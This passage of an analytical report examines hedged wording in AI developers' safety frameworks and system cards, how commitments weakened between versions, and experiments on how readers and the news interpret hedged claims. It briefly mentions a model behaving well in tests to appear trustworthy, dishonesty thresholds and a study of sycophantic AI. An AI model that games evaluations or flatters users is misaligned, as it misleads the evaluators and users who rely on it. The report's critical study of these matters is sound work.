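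The scores measure how closely each framework matches an ideal that the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They reflect what a company has written down, so a careful company with a document that lacks detail would score badly. Several companies have also replaced their frameworks since. The scores are therefore a weak guide to how safe any company is today, but anyone can read the scored frameworks and confirm that the thresholds are missing.

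Hedging alone did not lower a company's score. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on one security criterion with a standard that model theft should be "highly unlikely". It had set detailed security measures for each capability level, so readers could see what the standard required.

Zhu documents that until June 2026, xAI required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty, before release. It then replaced this rule with criteria for deciding whether each risk is "acceptable". The old rule was clear and easy to check, but it was not strict, since a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would have passed.

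The standard can also change, which a reader who takes "sufficiently" to mean a fixed level of risk would miss. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 likewise allows it to consider how much risk its model adds to that of models competitors have already released. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so its wording may soon change altogether.

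### Changes from one version to the next

Companies make promises in their frameworks, so it matters whether readers can tell when those promises change. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of practice as the strongest wording, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu counts a change as material if it moves the wording to a weaker level or alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who acts, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.

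In September 2025, Google DeepMind weakened its wording about updating safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Its previous framework said that tests and revised threat models "will" lead to updates. Version 3.0 says that updates "may" happen if monitoring after release shows a need.

Developers can also change the verbs in their commitments. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying its work whenever it couldn't keep up with the required safeguards. In version 2.0 it promised, for one such situation, to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". A reader could check whether Anthropic had paused, but couldn't check whether it had reduced risk to an acceptable level without knowing what level it accepts. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic did explain at length why it later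 removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.0.

For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer published some account of what it had changed. Zhu counted 392 material changes in these pairs:

| How the developer's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Pointed to it only vaguely | 134 | 34% |
| Did not identify it at all | 118 | 30% |

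Zhu reaches the headline figure of 64% by counting vague mentions as silence. These mentions often rely on a carefully neutral verb. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its change log describes this as "[a]djusting the update cadence", which could also describe more frequent updates. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI-driven research as progress substantially faster than in recent years, "e.g. 2x". It dropped the figure in version 3.0, and its announcement described the definitions of its capability levels as "sharpened".

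Meta's new framework allows the release of some models that the old one would have kept back. In its change log, Meta plainly states that the measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Much can depend on the word "mitigation", because under the new rule Meta may release such a model only if its mitigations are good enough.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. That share excludes 173 new commitments and counts a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%. So existing commitments mostly became weaker, but the frameworks as a whole may not have. Google DeepMind's latest revision, version 3.1, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

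Developers were also less clear about bad news. They failed to properly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They left out similar shares entirely, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so on these figures the gap came mostly from describing weakenings more vaguely.

These figures call for some caution. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human besides Zhu coded the changes independently. In one check, agreement on whether a developer had properly announced a change fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. The coders mostly disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or vague, and the 64% depends on that distinction. They agreed more often on whether the developer had mentioned a change at all, but the 30% for complete silence isn't firm either.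 It was 53% before Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, while the 64% had been 67%.

### Why developers hedge

Anthropic's main explanation is that the science is unsettled. It writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then make it safe. It admits that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like. It hopes to become more specific over time.

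OpenAI warned in its system card for the o1 model that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or more time might reveal further capabilities. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently strategic model could behave well in tests to look trustworthy. A precise pass mark on such tests could offer more assurance than the evidence supports.

Developers should drop a hedge of this kind when the evidence arrives, and sometimes they do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, said that Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold. Unsettled science is therefore a better reason to hedge in a framework than in a system card. A developer writes a framework before it knows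 what its next models can do, but it writes a system card after testing a model, when it should be able to report at least what it measured.

Security is another reason to withhold details of a safeguard, since they could help an attacker. Samadi accepts that security and commercial secrecy limit what companies can publish, and does not treat the gaps as proof of bad faith. But the gaps are large, because OpenAI's internal Safeguards Reports, which assess residual risk and the limits of each safeguard, would be central to judging a release, and the public doesn't generally see them in full. A success rate usually reveals less than a description of the attack, and OpenAI already publishes such rates for some safeguards.

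Competition also discourages firm promises. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Stelling and colleagues, however, warn that if each company measures its risk against its competitors, one company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to follow.

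Legal caution is harder to document, because a company gains little by announcing it. But the incentive is fairly clear. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and "we may consider a pause" is much harder to violate than "we will pause". Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public targets that are "not hard commitments". In one of the documents De and colleagues studied, Google recommended that governments take "a cautious approach" to AI liability, partly because the wrong rules might "place unfair blame".

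Critics reply that outsiders cannot hold a company to a vague promise, whatever the reason for the vagueness. Stelling and colleagues are milder than most, granting that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. But it works badly when regulators, customers and the public need to check whether the company has kept its word, and new laws increasingly assume that they can check.

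Their scores also give a rough idea of how much of the vagueness can be excused by the limits of current science. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap is widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices would earn 75%, against a median of 20%. In risk analysis (how much risk is acceptable and how well safeguards must work), they would earn only 28%, against a median of 17%. Developers could be much clearer about who makes decisions by copying one another, but none has yet shown how to define "safe enough".

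## What readers take hedged claims to mean

No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers of AI safety documents take "mitigate" or "prevent" to mean "eliminate". The available evidence comes from studies of how people interpret news headlines, scientific findings, health labels and advertisements. It suggests that readers often infer an effect the writer never claimed and often remember a weak claim as a strong one, though they probably don't take every strong verb to mean complete success.

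### Experiments on warnings about AI

The closest experiments on AI concern warnings, which describe a risk rather than a safeguard. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw only a generic disclaimer of the kind chatbots carry. The other four read cards with more specific warnings about language models. The cards covered risks either in general or for health questions, with or without an explanation of how those risks arise. Everyone then went through the same five sample conversations about health and answered questions about trust.

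People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information, by a little under half a standard deviation, and the health-specific cards lowered trust further. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, which is what a buyer or engineer reading a system card needs to decide.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Participants who read the cards had to spend at least five seconds on each one and then rate its importance, while the disclaimer group skipped this stage. The drop in trust could come from the extra time and attention as much as from the more specific language.

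*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Participants saw either no label or one of three labels: one disclosing that the system was AI, one disclosing that it was sycophantic, and one that also described the impact of sycophancy. The basic AI label made no detectable difference. The two sycophancy labels slightly lowered people's trust in the system and how objective they thought it was, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Research on whether a word matters should therefore measure what readers do as well as what they believe.

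### Which wordings readers tell apart

Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments on headlines such as "being breast fed makes children behave better". Participants rated or ranked the headlines by how far one thing caused the other. Their answers fell into three groups:

- Direct statements, such as "makes" and "increases", which they took to be the most causal.
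- Statements with "can", such as "can make" and "can increase".
- Weaker statements, such as "might cause", "linked" and "associated with".

Participants did not consistently distinguish between the wordings in the last group, such as "might cause" and "associated with." "Might cause" expresses an uncertain causal claim, while "associated with" expresses none. A journalist who changes "linked to" into "might cause" therefore makes a stronger claim, but most readers may not notice.

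Readers do notice some hedges. Headlines seemed less causal when they said "can increase" instead of "increases", so "the filter can block harmful requests" may well seem weaker than "the filter blocks harmful requests". But readers may treat hedges that limit different things as equivalent. They treated "might cause" and "associated with" alike, and could easily do the same with "may reduce" and "is designed to reduce", though Adams and colleagues didn't test that pair.

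A ranking also can't show how large an effect readers have in mind. A reader could rank "mitigated" below "eliminated" and still think a mitigated risk is almost zero.

In *On causal claims, contingencies, and inference*, Stephan and Waldmann (2020) measured readers' interpretations as numerical estimates. They told 200 people about biologists who had exposed one group of mice to a fictional chemical, left a second group unexposed, and checked both for a disease. Each participant read a one-sentence conclusion from the biologists, then used two sliders to estimate how many mice in each group had the disease. Only the wording of the conclusion varied between participants. The table gives the average estimates and the differences between them, which Stephan and Waldmann calculated before rounding.

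| Exposure to the chemical... | Exposed mice with the disease | Unexposed mice with the disease | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "causes" the disease | 60% | 22% | 38 |
| "increases the risk of" the disease | 51% | 21% | 31 |
| "can lead to" the disease | 43% | 20% | 22 |
| "is related to" the disease | 44% | 27% | 17 |

People pictured an effect about twice as large for "causes" as for "is related to", although none of the four conclusions contains a number. The overall trend was small compared with the variation between people (r = 0.18), so the wording only weakly predicts how large an effect any one reader will imagine.

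The 60% in the first row is the best evidence that readers allow for exceptions to plain verbs. People who read that the chemical "causes" the disease expected only 60% of the exposed mice to get it. If they interpret "prevents" the same way, they will expect a filter that "prevents" harmful answers to let some through.

It is quite uncertain whether these findings apply to claims about safety filters. Stephan and Waldmann tested only claims that something causes an effect, and left claims about prevention for later work. Readers may also have different expectations of software than of chemicals. Most people know that not everyone exposed to a harmful substance falls ill, but they may think that a filter, like a lock, either works or is broken.

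Nobody told the participants how common the disease was, so they made up a baseline of between 20% and 27% for the unexposed mice. A reader of "the filter reduced harmful answers" also has to guess the baseline unless the developer supplies it. Two readers could agree that "reduced" means a cut of about half and still disagree widely about how many harmful answers remain.

In a second experiment, Stephan and Waldmann showed another 280 people the results and asked how confident they were in a conclusion. When 26 of 72 exposed mice and 15 of 72 unexposed mice had the disease, average confidence was 65% that the chemical "causes" it and 76% that it "increases the risk" of it. With a much stronger effect, average confidence was 84% and 88%. So people hesitated to accept "causes" when they could see that the effect was weak. Putting the data next to a claim may make readers of safety research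 similarly cautious. Someone who sees how little OpenAI's confirmation policy lowered Astra's failure rate is unlikely to accept that it "prevents" failures.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some health claims on food that have only preliminary support, if the label carries a disclaimer. It has also studied whether shoppers can interpret graded wording. Packaging World's *Qualified health claims may mislead* reports that FDA researchers compared two formats that relied on wording with two that used school-style grades. They concluded that sentences using adjectives "do not correctly convey" how strong the science is. In a separate FDA experiment on claims about monounsaturated fats, consumers' average ratings of the evidence fell as the claims went from the strongest level to the weakest, under all three schemes tested. Shoppers can apparently put some graded claims in the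 right order, but a company can't assume they will understand the differences between its adjectives as intended.

### Effects that readers infer

Many claims about safeguards are only that two things occurred together, such as a new version of a model and a lower failure rate. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, tested how people interpret such claims. They used invented names such as "Themaglin" and "Pneuben" so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

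In the first study, 200 people read statements such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and chose which was more likely, that Themaglin causes Pneuben or that Pneuben causes Themaglin. Half of them saw letters instead of invented names. Participants chose the second item as the cause in 77% of answers with invented names and 62% with letters. The answers would have split about evenly if "associated with" suggested nothing about causes.

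The second study, with another 200 people, added a few words of context, as in "Themaglin is associated with a lower risk of Pneuben". The preferred direction reversed, and the preference became much stronger. People took the first item to be the cause in 82% to 94% of answers, depending on the wording. The share was highest for "lower risk" with invented names, which is also the wording most like a safety claim. Answers to the plain "associated with" statements now split roughly evenly, perhaps because the other statements had made people read them more carefully.

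The first two studies forced people to choose a cause. In the third, Gershman and Ullman gave 100 people another option, that some third factor was related to both items and neither caused the other. For plain "associated with", 53% took this option and 47% chose a cause. But when the statement mentioned a higher or lower risk or probability, the most common answer was that the first item caused the change.

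The third study is the fairest test because it lets participants answer that they infer no cause at all. Gershman and Ullman defend the forced choice, however, arguing that many people have learned to recite that correlation doesn't imply causation and will do so when prompted. They accept that participants may have read "Themaglin" as "taking Themaglin", which would make a causal interpretation more natural.

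If readers treat AI documents in the same way, they will credit safeguards with improvements that may have other causes. For example, a reader who sees Gray Swan's lower attack rate for Astra beside a description of a new filter will probably conclude that the filter lowered the rate.

Lassiter and Franke (2024), in *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language*, argue that inferring causation from a statement of correlation can be sensible. Their example is a sign on the lift doors at the University of Edinburgh that urges people to take the stairs and adds that active adults have greater cognitive function. Literally, the second part reports only a correlation, which could arise because people with better cognitive function exercise more. But the correlation would be a reason to take the stairs only if exercise improves cognition, so a reader who assumes that the writer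 is making a relevant point will infer that it does. Grice's driver reasons similarly when told about the garage round the corner.

On this view, readers work out what question the writer is trying to answer, so the details of a sentence should affect which cause they infer. Lassiter and Franke found that they do. When 203 people chose between two causes, 68% of those who read "A is associated with B" picked B, but only 30% of those who read "A and B are associated" did. When the sentence called one of the items a drug, 88% or 89% picked the drug, wherever it came in the sentence. People usually want to know what a drug does, and rarely what caused it. But opening the sentence with "Speaking of A" or "Speaking of B" to mark its topic did not shift the answers as predicted.

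Lassiter and Franke then tested whether these inferences affect decisions. About 200 people in each of two experiments imagined that they were running a colony in space. They had to choose between growing only a vital crop, xeliherb, and growing a second plant, ralocrop, alongside it. A science team gave one of four reports:

- High yields of xeliherb were "associated with" the presence of ralocrop.
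- Yields were high whenever colonists had grown ralocrop too.
- The two were associated, but ralocrop grew only on very fertile ground.
- The two were associated, but there was no evidence that growing ralocrop caused better yields.

People who read only that the two were associated chose to grow both plants about as often as people who read that growing ralocrop had been followed by high yields. The explicit denial in the fourth report made people less likely to grow both, but the difference was clear only in the experiment that mentioned a cost of growing the second plant.

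Lassiter and Franke acknowledge that their results can't rule out a bias towards seeing causes, and that just mentioning ralocrop might have made people think it was useful. Their argument also works best when the speaker wants to help, as a science team would want to help its own colony. A reader who assumes the same goodwill from a company selling a product is reasoning just as sensibly, but is more likely to be wrong.

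A caveat can make readers less likely to draw an unwarranted conclusion, but rewording the claim may work better. Calvin Isch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave 1,105 US adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, summaries of real social science studies that could not establish causes. The original summaries used causal language, and some participants read them unchanged. Others read them with a note explaining that the study couldn't show causation, with both that note and AI-labelled feedback pointing out the problem, or rewritten without causal language.

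When the researchers asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, all three changes lowered agreement. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), the note did at least as well as the rewriting. But participants also summarised the study in their own words, and there the order was different. The website Silicon Canals reports how many of these summaries made a causal claim:

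| What participants read | Summaries that made a causal claim |
|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% |
| Original with a note | 64.2% |
| Original with a note and feedback | 59.4% |
| Rewritten without causal language | 49.6% |

The drop with the note alone was small enough to be due to chance. Even after the rewriting, about half of these graduates described a cause that the text hadn't mentioned. When the researchers asked whether altering one factor would alter the other, none of the three changes made a detectable difference to the answers.

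These results are relevant to where developers place their caveats. OpenAI claimed to have "mitigated" the problems with dots and acknowledged in the next sentence that vulnerabilities remained. A reader could remember that caveat if asked and still tell a colleague that OpenAI had fixed the problems.

### Hedged claims about products

Advertisers have long used verbs that suggest more than they assert. Harris, McCoy and colleagues (1987), in *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength*, had 103 students read a story about a car journey that included 16 slogans from the radio, billboards and park benches. Each student saw eight in a strong version and eight in a weak one. For example, a medicine called Eradicold either "cures the flu" or "fights the flu", and Alka-Seltzer either "provides instant relief for" aches or "helps lessen" them. "Fights" and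 "helps lessen" are similar in meaning to "address" and "mitigate".

The students later tried to pick out each slogan from four options, two strong and two weak. They chose a strong option 45% of the time after reading a weak slogan, and a weak option 33% of the time after reading a strong one. Harris and colleagues conclude that people often remember implied claims as direct ones but much less often make the opposite mistake.

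The gap is real but smaller than that summary suggests. Guessing would get the strength wrong half the time, so an error rate of 45% means that the students hardly remembered whether a weak claim was weak. They also chose strong options about 56% of the time overall. The experiment therefore shows mostly that people forget hedges, and to a lesser extent that they replace them with something stronger.

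The error seems to happen quickly. When Harris and colleagues tested 35 other students without the intervening tasks, the error rate for weak slogans was 43%, almost the same as before. Searleman and Carter (1988), in *The effectiveness of different types of pragmatic implications found in commercials*, played 40 students 16 recorded commercials and asked whether claims about the products were true. The students often treated implied claims as if the commercials had stated them, particularly when they answered after a short delay. Slow forgetting can't explain that, so some students probably misunderstood the claims from the start.

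In *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims*, Harris, Trusty and colleagues (1989) repeated the memory test with slogans such as "stops common aches" and "helps lessen common aches". They again found that people often remembered weak claims as strong but seldom the reverse. When people did remember a weak claim correctly, they were more confident than when they correctly remembered a strong one, so some readers do notice and remember hedges.

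Studying a system card is very different from reading a slogan in passing. But a journalist who skims 200 pages on the day of release, or a manager who hears about the card in a meeting, may interpret its claims more like Harris's students than like a careful reader.

A more recent and much larger test used food supplements. In the United States, a supplement's maker can write "supports heart health" on the label but normally can't claim that the product prevents heart disease. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) showed each of 2,239 US adults one of four fish oil labels and asked how likely the product was to lower the risk of various diseases. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements don't prevent heart attacks.

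| Label | Thought fish oil was likely to lower the risk of a heart attack |
|---|---|
| No health claim | 53.9% |
| "Supports heart health" | 62.5% |
| "May reduce risk of coronary heart disease" | 60.3% |

A claim that used the vague word "supports" persuaded people as much as one that named the disease. The "may reduce" label raised belief in a benefit by about six percentage points, even though it had two hedges on the front and a fuller warning on the back, in smaller type, that the research was "supportive, but not conclusive".

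Assadourian and colleagues then asked 2,164 other people about Viadin H, a fictional supplement. About 40% of those who saw "Heart Health" or "Supports Heart Function" on the label thought it would help prevent heart attacks, roughly twice the share among those who saw a label about the brain. Nobody could have known about the supplement beforehand, so the difference must come from the label's wording.

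People in these surveys inferred a benefit from a phrase that doesn't assert one, as does a reader who takes "addressed" to mean "improved". The surveys don't show that people expected the product to eliminate the risk. The question was whether it was likely to "help lower or reduce" the risk, so someone who expected one fewer heart attack in a thousand could answer yes. No label used "prevents", so the surveys also can't show whether shoppers distinguish it from "reduces the risk of".

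Tobacco companies in the United States can apply to market a product as less risky than cigarettes. Such a claim is much like an AI developer's claim that a new model is safer than the last. *The effect of cigarette modified risk claims and brand on perceived risk* notes that studies typically find that these claims lead people to perceive less risk. That response is appropriate if the claim is true, unless people conclude that the product is safe.

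Some experts interviewed for *Considerations and Future Research Directions for E-Cigarette Warnings* feared that young people would take a proposed warning for snus, a type of smokeless tobacco, to mean that the product was safe. The proposed wording was that no tobacco product is safe but that this one "presents substantially lower risks to health than cigarettes". The experts were guessing, as the interviews didn't test any young people's reactions.

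### Knowledge, prior beliefs and trust

There is little direct evidence on whether experts read hedges more accurately than the public. Zhou and colleagues measured how much their participants knew about AI with a two-question test. Among people who saw only the generic disclaimer, those who knew less trusted chatbots more and were more confident that they could judge when to rely on them. The detailed cards lowered trust most among people who knew little, but only people who knew more became more confident about when to rely on AI. A detailed account of risk may therefore help an engineer decide how to use a model, but make an ordinary user warier without helping them decide.

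Skill with numbers may also help. Perrin (2024) gave 200 people excerpts from ordinary science news and found that more numerate readers were less likely to make biased judgements. Perrin couldn't assign people to be numerate, so some other difference between readers may explain the result.

General education doesn't seem to be enough to read these claims correctly, since everyone in the Pennsylvania experiment had a degree. Even specialists can go wrong when a document leaves them to guess, as the two annotators did when they decided that GPT-5 was supposed to maximise its own self-improvement. But specialists have one clear advantage in knowing that filters fail. An AI security researcher who reads "the filter prevents jailbreaks" will assume that some jailbreaks still work, based on knowledge of filters rather than anything in the sentence.

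That kind of background knowledge can outweigh the wording altogether. In the fish oil survey, people who already took fish oil gave much the same answers whichever label they saw. Among people who didn't take it, 56.0% of those who saw "supports heart health" expected it to lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 43.3% of those who saw no health claim. Assadourian and colleagues suggest that the fish oil users had already made up their minds. If the same is true of AI, a developer's choice of verb will matter least to its admirers and fiercest critics, and most to people hearing about the risk for the first time.

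Trust in the speaker should matter too, because the inferences Grice described all depend on assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Many Americans don't make that assumption about AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults, only 9.1% thought the companies' proposals for regulation were designed primarily to protect the public.

When a company writes "we mitigated the risk", readers may guess how much risk remains from how much they trust the company. A trusting reader may think the company would have mentioned any serious remaining problem, and conclude that there is none. A suspicious reader may think the company would have written "eliminated" if it could, and conclude that the safeguard barely works. None of the experiments described above changed only the speaker while keeping the hedged sentence the same, so the size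 of this effect is unknown.

### An experiment on AI safety documents

An experiment using Stephan and Waldmann's sliders could test whether readers take "mitigated" or "prevents" to mean "eliminated". Each participant would read a short passage in the style of a system card: "We sent the model 1,000 harmful requests, and it answered 200 of them. We then added a filter." One of eight endings, chosen at random, would complete the passage.

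| Ending | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| No further sentence | Whether mentioning a filter is enough to suggest that it works |
| "We have addressed harmful answers." | Whether "addressed" adds anything to that |
| "The filter mitigated harmful answers." | Whether readers expect some to remain |
| "The filter reduced harmful answers." | Whether "reduced" differs from "mitigated" |
| "The filter reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them." | Whether an explicit denial works better than "reduced" alone |
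| "The filter is designed to prevent harmful answers." | Whether readers notice that this is only a purpose |
| "The filter prevents harmful answers." | Whether readers allow for exceptions |
| "The filter eliminated harmful answers." | How people answer when the claim is complete |

The main question would be: "The developer sent the same 1,000 requests again with the filter on. How many do you think the model answered?" Participants would answer on a slider from 0 to 1,000, so they could also indicate that the filter did nothing or made things worse.

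Before seeing the slider, they would describe in their own words what the filter did. The Pennsylvania experiment shows that a direct question and a free summary can give different results, and a numerical question might itself suggest that some harmful answers remain. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same order in a test of food advertisements, starting with very general questions and gradually narrowing to the one that mattered most.

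After the slider, participants would give the lowest and highest numbers for which the passage would still be true. For "reduced", the literal answer is 0 to 199. This question would separate what readers think the developer claimed from what they guess happened. A reader who guesses 5 but accepts that 150 would also fit the sentence has understood "reduced" and is optimistic about filters, while a reader who accepts nothing above 0 has taken the word to mean "eliminated".

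The researchers should compare how many people answer 0, as well as the averages. If half the readers of "mitigated" answered 0 and the other half answered 200, the average would be 100, which would suggest that people expect a filter to halve the problem even though none of them do. The last ending in the table, "eliminated", provides the comparison. Some people won't believe in a perfect filter even when a developer claims one, so perhaps only 70% would answer 0 for that word. If 65% answered 0 for "mitigated", readers would be treating the two words as nearly the same, but if only 10% did, the worry would be largely unfounded.

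Assadourian and colleagues calculated that they needed 388 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. Testing eight endings with groups of that size would require 3,104 participants. Each participant should see only one ending, because people may read a sentence differently after comparing it with others, as they seem to have done with plain "associated with" in Gershman and Ullman's second study.

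Two further changes, each made at random for half the participants, would test the effects of baselines and trust. One would replace "answered 200 of them" with "answered some of them" and ask people to estimate the number answered before the filter as well as after. The other would attribute the passage to an independent testing body instead of the developer. Participants would answer questions about their trust in AI companies and their knowledge of AI only at the end, so the questions couldn't influence their reading of the passage.

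Researchers should then give the same test to people who use these documents at work, including engineers, buyers, journalists, regulators' staff and safety researchers. Few studies could recruit 3,104 people from any one of these groups, so each specialist could read several passages, each about a different safeguard and with a different verb. The researchers could then check whether answers to the first passage differ from answers to the rest.

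To test whether the wording affects decisions, researchers could ask participants to choose between letting an AI agent send emails by itself and paying someone to check each message first. If as many people skipped the checks after reading "mitigated" as after reading "eliminated", the difference in meaning would not have affected their decisions.

Some participants should answer again a day later without seeing the passage, since many people act on a system card long after they, or someone they spoke to, read it. Others should see the passage on a realistic page, beside a table of the results. If the table brings their estimates close to the true figure regardless of which verb the passage uses, developers could help readers more by publishing the numbers than by choosing a better word.

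## How wording changes between a document and the news

Most people who hear a claim about an AI safeguard get it from a news story, or only its headline, without reading the original document. By then, several writers may have shortened and rephrased the claim, and any of them could have dropped a hedge.

### Where a hedge can be lost

This table shows how an invented claim changes between the developer's report and a headline. The claim is about the filter that cut harmful answers from 200 to 20 in 1,000 requests. A reasonable writer might make each change.

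| Where | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | "In our test, the filter reduced harmful answers from 200 to 20 per 1,000 requests. We tested only English." | |
| Summary | "In our test, the filter greatly reduced harmful answers." | The numbers and the limit to English |
| Launch post | "Our new filter helps prevent harmful answers." | The test |
| News story | "The company says its new filter prevents harmful answers." | "Helps" |
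| Headline | "New AI filter stops harmful answers" | The company as the source |

The summary writer has a page or two for findings that may fill 200 pages. A launch post is for customers, who care more about what the product does than about what happened in a test, so a result in the past tense becomes a general statement in the present. The journalist cuts "helps" because it looks like padding, and the headline writer has room for about ten words. Someone who sees only the headline could easily think that the filter stops every harmful answer, even though nobody has made anything up.

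The developer writes the first three versions, so a hedge can disappear before any journalist sees the claim. A journalist who opens the full report can also restore what the launch post left out. The changes don't always favour the developer. The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 at first gave a higher risk than the body did.

### Who drops the hedge

Researchers have studied this most closely in health news, where a university's press release serves much the same purpose as a launch post. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, made a stronger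 causal claim from a correlation, or applied research on animals or cells more freely to people.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from the same universities.

| Type of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release didn't |
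|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causes | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

Most of the exaggeration about causes and animal research was already in the press release. Sumner and colleagues examined 261 news stories about correlational studies. At the rates in the table, roughly 105 of these exaggerated the causal claim. About 75 of those followed a press release that had done the same, and journalists introduced the exaggeration in the other 30 or so.

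The link disappeared for advice in the second study, possibly because advice is hard to score. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a reminder not to eat too much of it, the reminder counts as exaggeration. Some of the causal claims scored as exaggerated might not mislead anyone either. A change from "linked to" to "might cause" counted as exaggeration, though readers in the headline experiments described earlier treated the two phrases alike.

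Neither study could show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate an exciting finding independently. To test this, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health press releases just before publication. For one randomly chosen group of releases, the researchers suggested wording the headline and main claims to match the evidence, with "may" or "linked" for a correlation and a direct claim for an experiment. For a second group they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show a cause, and for a third, both changes. For the control group they suggested only a trivial change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press offices could refuse any suggestion.

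The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to adjust the release's claims, and in 52% when they hadn't. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The sentence about causes, usually a caveat, appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested it and in 10% when they hadn't, which could also be due to chance.

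These differences are small partly because many press offices were already writing cautiously. In the published releases, 76% of headlines matched the evidence with the researchers' suggestions and 70% without them, so journalists in both groups were reading much the same thing. Adams and colleagues also ignored the random groups and compared releases by what they actually said:

| What the researchers looked for in the news | When the release had it | When the release didn't |
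|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| A sentence about whether the study could show a cause | 20% | Under 1% |

This comparison is not randomised, so it has the same weakness as the two earlier studies. But for the sentence about causes, it fits the randomised results well. About 40% of releases contained such a sentence when the researchers had suggested one, and 17% when they hadn't. If a fifth of stories repeat the sentence when the release contains it, that gap of 23 percentage points between releases should produce a gap of nearly five points between stories. The gap in the trial was five points. Journalists almost never wrote such a sentence unless the release contained one, so the release was probably their source.

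Press offices and journalists seem to change the wording in different ways. Most of the overstated causal claims started in press releases, but when a release included an explicit sentence about causes, about four in five news stories left it out.

News stories kept cautious wording more often when it was part of the claim itself. Among observational studies, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim when the press release did, compared with 34% when it didn't. A developer who wants a limit to reach the public should probably put it in the same sentence as the claim, as in "reduced but did not eliminate".

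### Whether caution costs coverage

Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases get more coverage than cautious ones. Of the releases that overstated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those that didn't. In the study by Bratton and colleagues, the figures were 57% and 56%. Press officers may exaggerate because they think a cautious release will get no coverage.

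None of the differences in either study was large enough to rule out chance. But across three types of exaggeration and two studies, the exaggerated releases made the news more often in all six comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The British studies are too small to rule out a similar benefit. For causal claims in the 2011 releases, the data are compatible with anything from a 9-point loss to a 22-point gain.

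The randomised trial is more reassuring. News outlets covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had tried to match their claims to the evidence. They covered 53% of releases for which the researchers had suggested a sentence about causes and 56% of the rest, a difference that could again be due to chance. But because the releases in each group ended up with similar wording, the trial could have missed a modest drop in coverage for more cautious releases.

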